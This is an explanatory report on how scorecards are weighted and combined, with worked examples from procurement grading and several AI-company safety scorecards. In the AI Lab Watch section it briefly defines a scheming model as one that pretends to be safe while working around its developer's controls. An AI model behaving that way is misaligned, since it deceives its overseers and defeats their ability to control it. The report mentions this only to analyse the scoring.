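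GAO also asked whether the new method was likely to change anything. Officials in the small-business offices of four departments said they were generally not altering their work because of it, though one agency had started to monitor subcontracts more closely. Some officials wanted to see more years of results first. Four hand-picked departments can't represent all 24, and GAO interviewed them soon after the first results came out. Still, the interviews suggest that publishing the results matters more than the exact formula. One agency that met its overall goal but was missing some of its group goals had directed extra effort towards those groups, which it could do only because SBA publishes the group results separately.

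SBA later hired a contractor, Optimal Solutions Group, to evaluate both the new method and the whole scorecard (SBA, 2021). The contractor finished in March 2021 and made eight recommendations to create more opportunities for small businesses and help agencies meet their goals. GAO judged the evaluation well designed. It also accepted that SBA had fixed its publishing process, in which two people now check each scorecard before release.

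SBA appears to be planning another revision. GovCon Intelligence's *When the numbers don't add up* reports that from fiscal 2026 SBA plans to give 15% of the grade to a new category for veteran-owned firms, which already count under prime contracts and subcontracts. It estimates that these firms will account for about a quarter of the grade in total. The reported weights add up to 110%, which would not be a problem if SBA divided by their sum.

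### Two groups of AI companies behind one average

The 53.3% average in the White House study also combines two groups with very different scores. Six of the sixteen companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. Wang and colleagues report that these six averaged 74.4% and the other ten 40.7%. The lowest score among the members was 66.7%, well above the overall average, while the highest among the rest was IBM's 53.3%, equal to that average.

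The average also depends on how many companies of each kind signed. Ten of the sixteen were outside the Forum, so they pull the average down. With no change in any company's behavior, the average would be 57.6% if the two groups counted equally, and 69.0% if the White House had stopped after the first seven signatories.

Membership itself may explain some of the gap, because the Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Or the companies that joined may already have been doing more, with larger safety teams and more to publish about their models. Part of the gap also comes from the scoring, because companies passed one indicator, on having a forum that shares information about risks, largely by being members.

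Another possible explanation is that some commitments, such as the one on model weights, did not suit companies that mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to particular companies or to one layer of the supply chain, such as firms that train models or firms that build products on them.

Their published scores allow a rough test of these last two explanations. The table shows both averages recalculated without the indicators in question. Its last row assumes that all six members were among the seven companies that passed the indicator on sharing risks.

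| Indicators counted | Six members | Other ten | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 134 of 180 (74.4%) | 122 of 300 (40.7%) | 33.8 |
| Without the three on model weights | 126 of 162 (77.8%) | 119 of 270 (44.1%) | 33.7 |
| Without vacuous passes | 129 of 175 (73.7%) | 91 of 269 (33.8%) | 39.9 |
| Without the one on sharing risks through a forum | 128 of 174 (73.6%) | 121 of 290 (41.7%) | 31.8 |

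Removing the commitment on model weights barely changes the gap between Forum members and other companies, because members did badly on it too. Removing the vacuous passes, given for promises that did not apply, widens the gap by six points, because 31 of the 36 went to companies outside the Forum. The indicator that rewards membership accounts for only about two points of the gap.

Commitments that don't suit a company may still explain some of the rest. For example, a company that builds on other firms' models has less reason to run its own red-teaming for biological weapons, and the scorers didn't give it a default pass on that. To test this explanation, someone would have to judge whether each indicator suits each company without looking at the scores.

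The date of signing is harder to separate from Forum membership. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The July group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that its business practices already fitted the commitments better. However, six of those seven companies were Forum members, and none of the later signatories was. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. That gives no sign that signing early went with a higher score outside the Forum, though one company is very little evidence.

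Membership is probably a proxy for something more basic, such as a company's size or whether it trains frontier models. A future scorecard could record what each company does before scoring it and report frontier model developers separately from companies that mainly build on existing ones. With only sixteen companies, some groups would be very small, so it should show individual scores beside the group averages.

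## Setting weights and finding out what they do

After choosing the items, baselines and subgroups, a scorecard's builder decides how much each item counts. A stated weight is the share of the total that the builder assigns to an item or group of items, such as the 50% for prime contracts in the American procurement scorecard. An implicit weight is the share a group receives only because the builder split it into many or few items. An effective weight is how much a group contributes to differences in the final scores, given how widely its own scores vary. A group can have a large stated weight and almost no effective weight, so the published percentages may not show what decided a ranking.

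### Weights that come from splitting

Wang and colleagues counted indicators instead of assigning weights to the eight White House commitments. Public reporting therefore made up 23.3% of the total (7 of 30 indicators), and rewards for outsiders who report flaws made up 6.7% (2 of 30). If the commitments counted equally, each would make up 12.5%.

Public reporting has so many indicators because of how the White House worded the commitment. Three of the seven, on capabilities, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses, come from one sentence listing what companies should report. If that sentence had asked for "a full report on each model", there might have been one indicator instead of those three.

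A reader can give the eight commitments equal weight by averaging a company's pass rates across them. Wang and colleagues print these averages, unlabelled, under their table of commitment scores, but they rank the companies by the plain count.

| Company | Passes out of 30 | Indicators count equally | Commitments count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 77.1% |
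| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 63.1% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | 44.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Average of all sixteen | 16 | 53.3% | 49.1% |

IBM and Cohere lose the most among these companies because more than a third of their passes were for public reporting. Microsoft overtakes Google, although Google passed one more indicator. Google did better by one indicator on each of red-teaming, public reporting and research on risks to society, while Microsoft did better by one on each of model weights and rewards for outsiders. When commitments count equally, a pass is worth more in a commitment that has few indicators:

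Google's advantage: 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/4 = 0.73 of a commitment

Microsoft's advantage: 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 of a commitment

Microsoft's lead also depends on counting the two indicators on rewards for outsiders separately. The White House text treats them as alternatives, and Google met one of them. If they are merged into a single item that a company passes by meeting either one, Google leads again, by 78.4% to 73.5%. Counting the commitments equally stops the number of indicators from affecting a commitment's weight, but it makes each decision within a commitment with few indicators matter more. For example, Palantir's three default passes on model weights are worth 10 points under the plain count and 12.5 when commitments count equally.

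Weighting the eight commitments equally is probably easier to defend than weighting the 30 indicators equally, since the companies signed the commitments and never saw the indicators. But the division into eight headings was also a drafting choice, and counting them equally makes using AI on cancer and climate change as important as protecting model weights. Someone building a score who has no strong reason to prefer either version can publish both. Here, most companies' ranks differ by only a place or two between the versions.

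### SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria

The assessment of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI has stated weights at every level. They judged twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they grouped into four dimensions:

- risk identification, which covers finding known and unknown risks and working out how each could lead to harm;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would trigger stronger safeguards;
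- risk treatment, which covers the safeguards themselves and the checks that they still work;
- risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them.

Each dimension counts for 25% of the total, although risk identification has nine criteria, risk analysis 15, risk treatment 21 and governance 20. If each criterion counted equally, risk identification would make up 14% of the total and risk treatment 32%.

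The weights are nested, so a criterion's share of the total comes from multiplying the weights above it. A policy to halt development when the required safeguards are not ready counts for 20% of its group, which is 65% of risk analysis:

20% × 65% × 25% = 3.25% of the total

Covering the main risks described in the research literature counts for 50% × 40% × 25%, or 5%. Stelling and colleagues set these weights by their own judgement of what matters for managing risk. They published the weights and the scores, so someone who thinks a promise to halt matters more than a complete list of risks can recalculate the totals.

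| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
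| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no developer reached 50% in any dimension. None scored above 10% on committing to look for risks not yet identified. The median score was 6% for safeguards against losing control of a model, and 0% for having an executive whose job is to oversee risk.

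These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which developed their practices over decades, and they describe the result as an aspirational benchmark. They also judged only the text of each framework, so a developer that made detailed promises and ignored them would still score well. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Anthropic's 34% therefore measures how well its written framework meets the criteria, not how many of its promises it kept or how much risk it removed.

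The scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which still contained the general promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, though these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

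SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The framework belongs to G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall. G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers, a criterion on which no other developer scored above 25%. That score may well be fair, since G42's framework lists the posts represented on the committee, and readers can check the published reasons. But a company would be expected to do well on criteria set by people who had helped it, and having an outsider score that one framework would have removed the doubt.

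### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues calculated the peer ceiling by taking the highest score that any developer achieved on each criterion and combining these scores with the usual weights. The result is 51%, nearly three times the median. They take this as evidence that developers could promise much more than they do without inventing anything new. The appendix gives 52%, so the figure is best read as "about half".

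The ceiling is more informative for each dimension than for the total. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good practices exist but most developers haven't adopted them. Companies can borrow audit departments and board committees from banking or aviation. In risk analysis, combining the best practices yields only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that nobody may yet know how to do risk analysis well for AI, in which case improving it would depend more on research than on companies' willingness.

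The ceiling may be a little too high. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the paper's five leaders in model capabilities. Companies outside that group may find bold promises easier to write because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ceiling also uses the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so overly generous marks can raise it. A single criterion can also make a noticeable difference. Without G42's committee, the best score for a risk committee would fall from 90% to 25%, which would lower the ceiling by a full point.

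### Moving the weights

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is only one point when the four dimensions count equally:

Anthropic: (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25

OpenAI: (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4 = 33.25

Suppose that a reader thinks risk analysis matters twice as much as any other dimension, because safeguards are hard to judge unless the company has said how much risk it will accept. Risk analysis then counts for 40% and the others for 20% each:

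Anthropic: (26 + 2 × 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 5 = 31.6

OpenAI: (32 + 2 × 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 5 = 32.2

OpenAI is now ahead. Doubling risk treatment instead has a similar effect on Meta and Google DeepMind.

| Weights | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equal | 34.25 | 33.25 | 21.25 | 20.25 |
| Risk analysis doubled | 31.6 | 32.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| Risk treatment doubled | 35.6 | 34.2 | 21.0 | 21.6 |

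A reader can also calculate the weight at which two companies swap places. If risk analysis counts k times as much as each of the other dimensions, Anthropic and OpenAI tie when 116 + 21k = 105 + 28k, which gives k = 11 ÷ 7, or about 1.57. Risk analysis then has 34.4% of the total weight. Meta and Google DeepMind happen to tie when risk treatment has the same share. A reader who would give either dimension a larger share would reverse the published order of that pair.

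Both reversals are narrow, and one depends on which of the assessment's tables is used, because the dimension scores in the appendix differ slightly from those in the main results. With the appendix scores, OpenAI still overtakes Anthropic when risk analysis counts double, by 31.8 to 31.6, but Google DeepMind stays behind Meta when risk treatment counts double, by 21.2 to 21.6. The dimension scores are also rounded to whole percentages, and rounding alone could produce gaps this small, so the scores don't reliably separate the two companies in either pair.

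Other parts of the ranking are much less sensitive to the weights. OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven developers in all four dimensions, so no set of weights could put any of those nine ahead of it. The exceptions are Anthropic and G42, and G42 could overtake it only if governance had at least about 77% of the weight. Checking whether one organisation beats another on every part takes a minute and settles many arguments about weights.

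### How spread changes a weight's effect

If every organisation gets the same score on an item, that item can't affect their ranking, no matter how much weight it has. The White House study has three such indicators: reporting capabilities and joining a forum, which every company passed, and helping citizens understand AI, which none passed. Together they have a tenth of the implicit weight but no effective weight, because they raise or lower everyone's score by the same amount.

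Between this extreme and the other, where all the differences come from one group, influence depends on spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, written σ. For a score S made of two groups with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the variance is

Var(S) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ × cov(x₁, x₂)

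The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when organisations that do well in one group tend to do well in the other. With more than two groups, each pair has its own such term. A group's effect on the differences between totals therefore depends on its weight, its spread and its covariance with the other groups. The scorecard's designers directly control only the weight.

In SaferAI's table, the standard deviation of scores is about 12 points for governance and 7 for risk analysis. Each has a stated weight of 25%, but if the dimensions were unrelated, governance would account for 38% of the variance in the totals and risk analysis for under 13%. The actual influence of the four dimensions is more even because developers that do well in one often do well in the others.

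A formula from the 1960s takes these connections into account. It defines the effective weight of group i as

eᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, S) ÷ Var(S)

The effective weights of all the groups add up to 100%, which makes them easy to compare with the stated ones. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out two weaknesses. An effective weight can be negative, in which case it makes no sense as a share, and the formula assumes that the total rises in a straight line with each group's score. They propose a measure called the correlation ratio:

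ηᵢ² = Var(E[S | xᵢ]) ÷ Var(S)

Here E[S | xᵢ] is the average total among organisations with the same score in group i. If those averages vary nearly as much as the totals, knowing an organisation's score in that group is almost enough to predict its total. The ratio is also the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that group's score were fixed. If the relationship between the group's scores and the totals is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation, which any spreadsheet can calculate. SaferAI's table covers only twelve developers, too few to fit a curve, so this section uses the squared correlation instead.

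| Dimension | Stated weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight | Squared correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 8.0 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Risk analysis | 25% | 6.9 | 17% | 0.60 |
| Risk treatment | 25% | 11.2 | 31% | 0.79 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 12.1 | 32% | 0.70 |

The squared correlations add up to more than 1 because the dimensions overlap. Either treatment or governance has the most influence, depending on the measure, but risk analysis has the least on both. By effective weight, governance counts for nearly twice as much as risk analysis.

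Paruolo and colleagues show how much a component's influence can differ from its weight, using the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to staff members' publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. Publications therefore count 49 times as much. If the dean rescaled all three to the same variance, but teaching and administration had a correlation of 0.7, publications would have about a third of the influence of either.

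Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps between stated weight and actual influence in published indexes. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence. The 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, gave its four measures weights from 11% to 33%. All four had nearly the same influence, because countries that did well on one did well on the rest. Paruolo and colleagues called weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

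Index builders often can't give each part of an index its intended influence by adjusting the weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights needed to do this for five indexes. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative, which would mean taking marks away for good performance.

They conclude that a weight in an average sets how much of one score can make up for a loss in another. In the hospital contract, a weight of 6 made the generator test count as much as six other passes. In SaferAI's total, a developer can make up for a point lost in risk treatment with a point gained in governance. Anyone setting weights should ask whether they would accept such a trade, because the total will be calculated that way.

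### A large weight with little influence

AI Lab Watch (2025) is a website where the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scores AI companies on safety. He weights his criteria by how important they currently are for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. The second consideration is useful because it reduces the weight of things that outsiders can't measure well. The American procurement scorecard did the opposite when it doubled the weight of subcontracting figures that nobody could verify.

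In July 2025 he scored seven companies in each of seven categories. Their totals were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI, 5% for Meta, 3% each for xAI and Microsoft, and 1% for DeepSeek. The effective weights below follow from his published scores.

| Category | Stated weight | Lowest and highest score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risks | 27% | 0% to 44% | 47% |
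| Preventing harm from scheming models | 21% | 2% to 8% | 2% |
| Supporting safety research | 14% | 0% to 68% | 31% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 0% to 12% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 0% to 5% | 2% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 0% to 35% | 8% |
| Planning | 6% | 0% to 26% | 4% |

A scheming model pretends to be safe while working to get around its developer's controls. Stein-Perlman gave the scheming category the second-largest weight, but it barely affects the ranking because all seven companies scored close to zero on it. The research category has two thirds of that weight but about thirteen times as much influence on the ranking.

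This doesn't show that he chose the wrong weights. The scheming category takes about 20 points off every company's total, even though it has little effect on their order. A company that raised its score there to 50% would gain about ten points. Effective weights depend on the companies' current scores, so they would change as soon as one company did much better on scheming.

For the same reason, it would be a mistake to correct every difference in spread. The standard correction expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Google DeepMind's 8% on scheming is a very poor score, but it would become an outstanding result, 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Each company's total would also depend on which others were in the table. In SaferAI's case, the correction would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, at 1.53 standard deviations above the average against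 1.45. This result is a further sign that the two are close, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether either company is safe.

Stein-Perlman's choice of weights has little effect on his ranking. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, with the other four still far behind. On the site, he calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), which announced the scorecard, one reader asked why he displayed so many figures if he felt uneasy about them. He replied that they were informative and much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find where companies differ most. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, and nobody answered.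 Readers can use the scores to compare companies, but the total has no unit, so 37% means little by itself.

### Ways to choose weights

Equal weights are the usual choice when people can't agree on a better set. They are simple to explain, and a builder can't easily use them to favour a preferred result. They work reasonably well when items are of similar importance, as ten repair deadlines in a contract might be, but badly when a late report counts as much as a failed generator. The builder also has to decide whether to weight indicators or commitments equally, and the White House scores show that the two choices can produce different rankings.

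When items differ in importance, experts can set the weights. Budget allocation, a common method, has each expert divide 100 tokens among the items. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare items two at a time, and a calculation turns the comparisons into weights. Experts know things that a plain count ignores, such as how often a backup generator is actually needed. But the result depends on who is on the panel, and a security specialist and a civil-rights lawyer would probably divide their tokens very differently. Averaging their weights hides the disagreement, so it is more honest to recalculate the total with each expert's weights and print the range. Paruolo and colleagues also object that experts allocate tokens by importance, while in the formula the weights act as rates of exchange, setting how much of one item makes up for a loss on another. Asking experts directly about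 these trade-offs would help.

Weights have a clearer meaning when they are based on expected harm. The weight of an item is then the extra chance of harm if the organisation fails it, multiplied by how bad the harm would be. In the hospital contract, suppose that failing the generator test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs £10 million, which is an expected harm of £10,000 a year. If missing any one of the other four targets costs £2,000 a year in wasted time, the generator test should have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1 each. The supplier that misses only the generator test then scores 4 ÷ 9, or 44%.

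But the answer depends on a probability that few people can estimate. If the chance is 1 in 100, the weight rises to 50 and the same supplier scores 7%. A hospital could look up records of power cuts and generator failures, but no such records exist for severe harm from AI. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were. Expected harm is the best method for contracts with a long history of failures, but for AI safety commitments it is mainly useful for making experts write down their assumptions.

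There is a good case for asking the public how to weight targets for public services, because they pay for the services and live with the results. Patients may care more than managers do about how quickly someone answers the telephone. But the answers will depend on the survey's wording and on how much people know. Few people could say how many points a programme to detect disloyal staff should get compared with a bug bounty. Surveys are therefore better for weighting outcomes that people have experienced than for weighting technical safeguards. A majority may also give little weight to a service that only a minority needs, such as wheelchair access.

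A statistical method called principal component analysis can also produce weights, by finding the combination of items that varies most between organisations. It avoids arguments about values by ignoring how much anyone cares about each item. An item gets a large weight if its scores vary widely and move together with scores on other items. Paruolo and colleagues report that the method isn't widely used to set weights because the results are hard to interpret, and that one well-known index of market regulation switched from it to a simpler method.

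The last option is to give each organisation the weights that suit it best. With SaferAI's scores, a builder might require every dimension to have at least 15% of the weight and let each developer put the remaining 40% on its strongest dimension. Anthropic would choose governance:

0.15 × (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) + 0.40 × 49 = 40.2

OpenAI would give risk treatment the most weight and score 35.2. Cohere would do the same and score 9.5. The method's main attraction is that Cohere can't blame its low position on weights it would have picked itself. The method suits comparisons between organisations that have good reasons for different priorities. However, it gives every developer its most favourable score and lets each one play down the area it has neglected. Each score also has its own formula, so the scores no longer measure the same thing. The 15% minimum weight is itself a judgement about importance,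 since without it Anthropic could be scored on governance alone and get 49%.

For a contract, the buyer should normally base the weights on the consequences of failure and write them into the agreement before work starts, so that neither side can adjust them once the results are in. For voluntary AI commitments, nobody has agreed on the weights and the consequences of failure are very uncertain, so weighting the commitments equally is a reasonable default for the headline figure. The weights most favourable to each company work better as a check on whether a company near the bottom has any grounds for complaint.

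## Combining items: averages, minimum standards and all-or-none rules

After setting the weights, the builder still has to choose a rule for combining the items. These rules differ mainly in how far they allow a high score on one item to make up for a low score on another, which is called compensation.

In an invented example, a hospital scores two suppliers out of 100 on fire safety and on cleaning. Supplier A scores 60 on both. Supplier B scores 20 on fire safety and 100 on cleaning.

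| Rule | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 45 |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 |
| All-or-none, with a pass mark of 50 on each item | Pass | Fail |
| Mean capped at 40 if fire safety is below 50 | 60 | 40 |

For n items with equal weights and scores x₁ to xₙ, the formulas are

Arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

Geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

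Minimum = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

All-or-none = 1 if every item reaches its pass mark, otherwise 0

Capped mean = the arithmetic mean if every essential item reaches its minimum standard, otherwise the mean or the cap, whichever is lower

With an arithmetic mean, a point gained on cleaning always makes up for a point lost on fire safety, however low the fire safety score already is. The geometric mean allows less compensation the further apart the scores are. At Supplier B's scores, one more point on fire safety would make up for losing about five on cleaning.

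Better cleaning can't raise Supplier B's score under either the minimum or the all-or-none rule. The all-or-none rule also discards how far B fell short. The capped mean lets good cleaning make up for weak fire safety, but only if fire safety is at least tolerable. Its drawback is a jump at the threshold, where raising B's fire safety from 49 to 50 would raise its score from 40 to 75.

### Substitutes, layers and links

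The right rule depends on how the items work together. If two items are substitutes, so that either one is enough, only the higher score should count, as with the two kinds of bug bounty in the White House commitments. An arithmetic mean suits items whose benefits add up, such as repairs finished by two separate crews.

Other safeguards work as independent layers, each with a chance to stop what the others let through. Suppose three filters stop 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts to misuse a model. If they fail independently, the share that they stop together is

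1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 99%

The arithmetic mean of the three is only 73%, which greatly understates the protection. A strong layer does make up for a weak one here. But the 99% holds only if the filters fail independently, and an attacker who finds one trick that works on all three may face little more protection than the 90% the best filter gives alone.

A third kind of safeguard works only if every link holds. Suppose a company must notice a dangerous ability in a model, report it to someone with authority, and then get that person to stop the release. If the first two steps each succeed 90% of the time and the last succeeds 50% of the time, the whole process succeeds

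0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5%

of the time. The arithmetic mean is 77%, nearly twice the true figure. The minimum, 50%, is closer and gives an upper limit, since a chain can't be more reliable than its weakest link. The geometric mean is 74%, which is too high as an estimate of success, but it ranks chains of the same length in the right order because it is calculated from the same product.

The safeguards on model weights only partly back each other up. A thief who gets past the firewall may still meet encryption, but one who can bribe an employee may bypass both. When attackers can choose their route, security depends most on the weakest one.

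### A change of rule in the Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from the arithmetic to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give Benin as a worked example, with scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income on a scale from 0 to 1. The geometric mean is 0.515, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

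Within education, UNDP still uses the arithmetic mean. Benin scores 0.578 for the schooling its children can expect and 0.213 for the schooling its adults have had, which average 0.396. UNDP lets a high score on one fully offset a low score on the other because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are trying hard to get every child into school. An index can therefore use different rules at different levels.

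NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), a post from a development research institute at New York University, held the data constant and found that the new rule alone produced sizeable falls for countries with low scores, which are disproportionately in Sub-Saharan Africa. A defence of the rule in NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* argued that people should judge a method by its principles, not by which region it makes look worse. The rule's principle was that people gain more from an improvement in something when they have less of it.

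The defence is right about how to choose a rule, but readers still need the critic's calculation to interpret the results, since a country could score lower under the new formula without having become poorer or less healthy. As with a changed target, publishing scores under both formulas for that year would separate the effect of the new formula from real changes in the country.

Low scorers generally do better under the arithmetic mean, as the OECD handbook notes, but the geometric mean gives them more reason to improve their weakest area. The handbook also describes a method that compares organisations two at a time and keeps only their order on each item, so a huge lead on one item can't make up for a deficit on another. However, this method ignores the size of every gap, and it will still rank one organisation first even if all of them are unsafe.

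### How the AI Safety Index combines its grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the best-known scorecards of AI companies, and it uses the arithmetic mean. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mainly from public documents, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five returned.

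Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. The grading scales set absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade merely by being better than its rivals. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the total.

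The letters stand for numbers on the American grade-point scale: A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
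| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety, which covers a company's preparation for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain across the industry. The Future of Life Institute is not entirely consistent about the grades, since its written findings put the best grade in this domain at C- and, in one place, give OpenAI an overall C+.

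Strengths can offset weaknesses within a domain, before anyone averages the domain scores. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential safety. The three companies scored above the rest only because they had published more research in related fields and supported outside researchers. In governance, by contrast, reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company, even though they thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. Leaving the weights to experts allows this kind of judgement, which would be difficult to capture in a formula. But readers can't reproduce it, particularly as the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

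### Anthropic's C+ under other rules

Converting Anthropic's six letters into numbers gives an average of

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference probably comes from rounding. The Institute appears to round letter grades down, since OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C despite being only 0.02 short of a C+. If it did the same in each domain, Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment could represent any score from 2.3 to just under 2.7. With the same rounding in all six domains, the true average could be anywhere between 2.55 and about 2.90, which includes the published 2.66. All nine companies also have published scores higher than the average of their letter grades, as we would expect if the Institute rounded down.

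The geometric mean of Anthropic's letters is

(2.3 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 1.3 × 3.0 × 3.3)^(1/6) ≈ 2.45

This is only a tenth of a point below the arithmetic mean, so changing the rule adds little penalty for the D+ in existential safety. But under the geometric mean, the same gain counts for more when it raises a low grade. If Anthropic raised existential safety by 0.7, from a D+ to a C, the geometric mean would rise by 0.18. The same gain in information sharing, from a B+ to an A, would add 0.08. Under the arithmetic mean, either would add 0.12.

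Anthropic's minimum is 1.3, the value of its D+. The table below also shows a capped mean, which limits a company's score to 1.7, a C-, if any of its domain grades is below a C-.

| Company | Mean of letters | Geometric mean | Minimum | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 | 1.70 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 | 1.70 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 1.70 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |
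| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean multiplies the grades together, and an F counts as zero, so a single F makes the result zero. Six of the nine companies have at least one F. Meta therefore ties with Mistral, although Meta has one F and Mistral has five. If Meta raised its F to a D-, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 1.11, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 1.05 to 1.17. Anthropic's weakest domain thus barely lowers its geometric mean, while Meta's single F cancels all its other grades.

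These zeros are partly an effect of rounding. Mistral's published 0.33 is the average of six domain scores, so those scores add up to about 2. Its D- can account for less than 1 point of that, so its five Fs must contribute about 1 point in total, and at least some are not true zeros. Calculating a geometric mean would require the unrounded domain scores, which the Institute does not print in its table.

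Another remedy is to add a constant to every score before multiplying and subtract it afterwards. UNDP adds one year to every figure when it measures inequality in schooling, because some adults have had none. Adding 1 to each of Meta's grades gives it a geometric mean of 0.96, but adding 0.1 gives 0.76. The constant determines how much an F lowers the mean, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one value.

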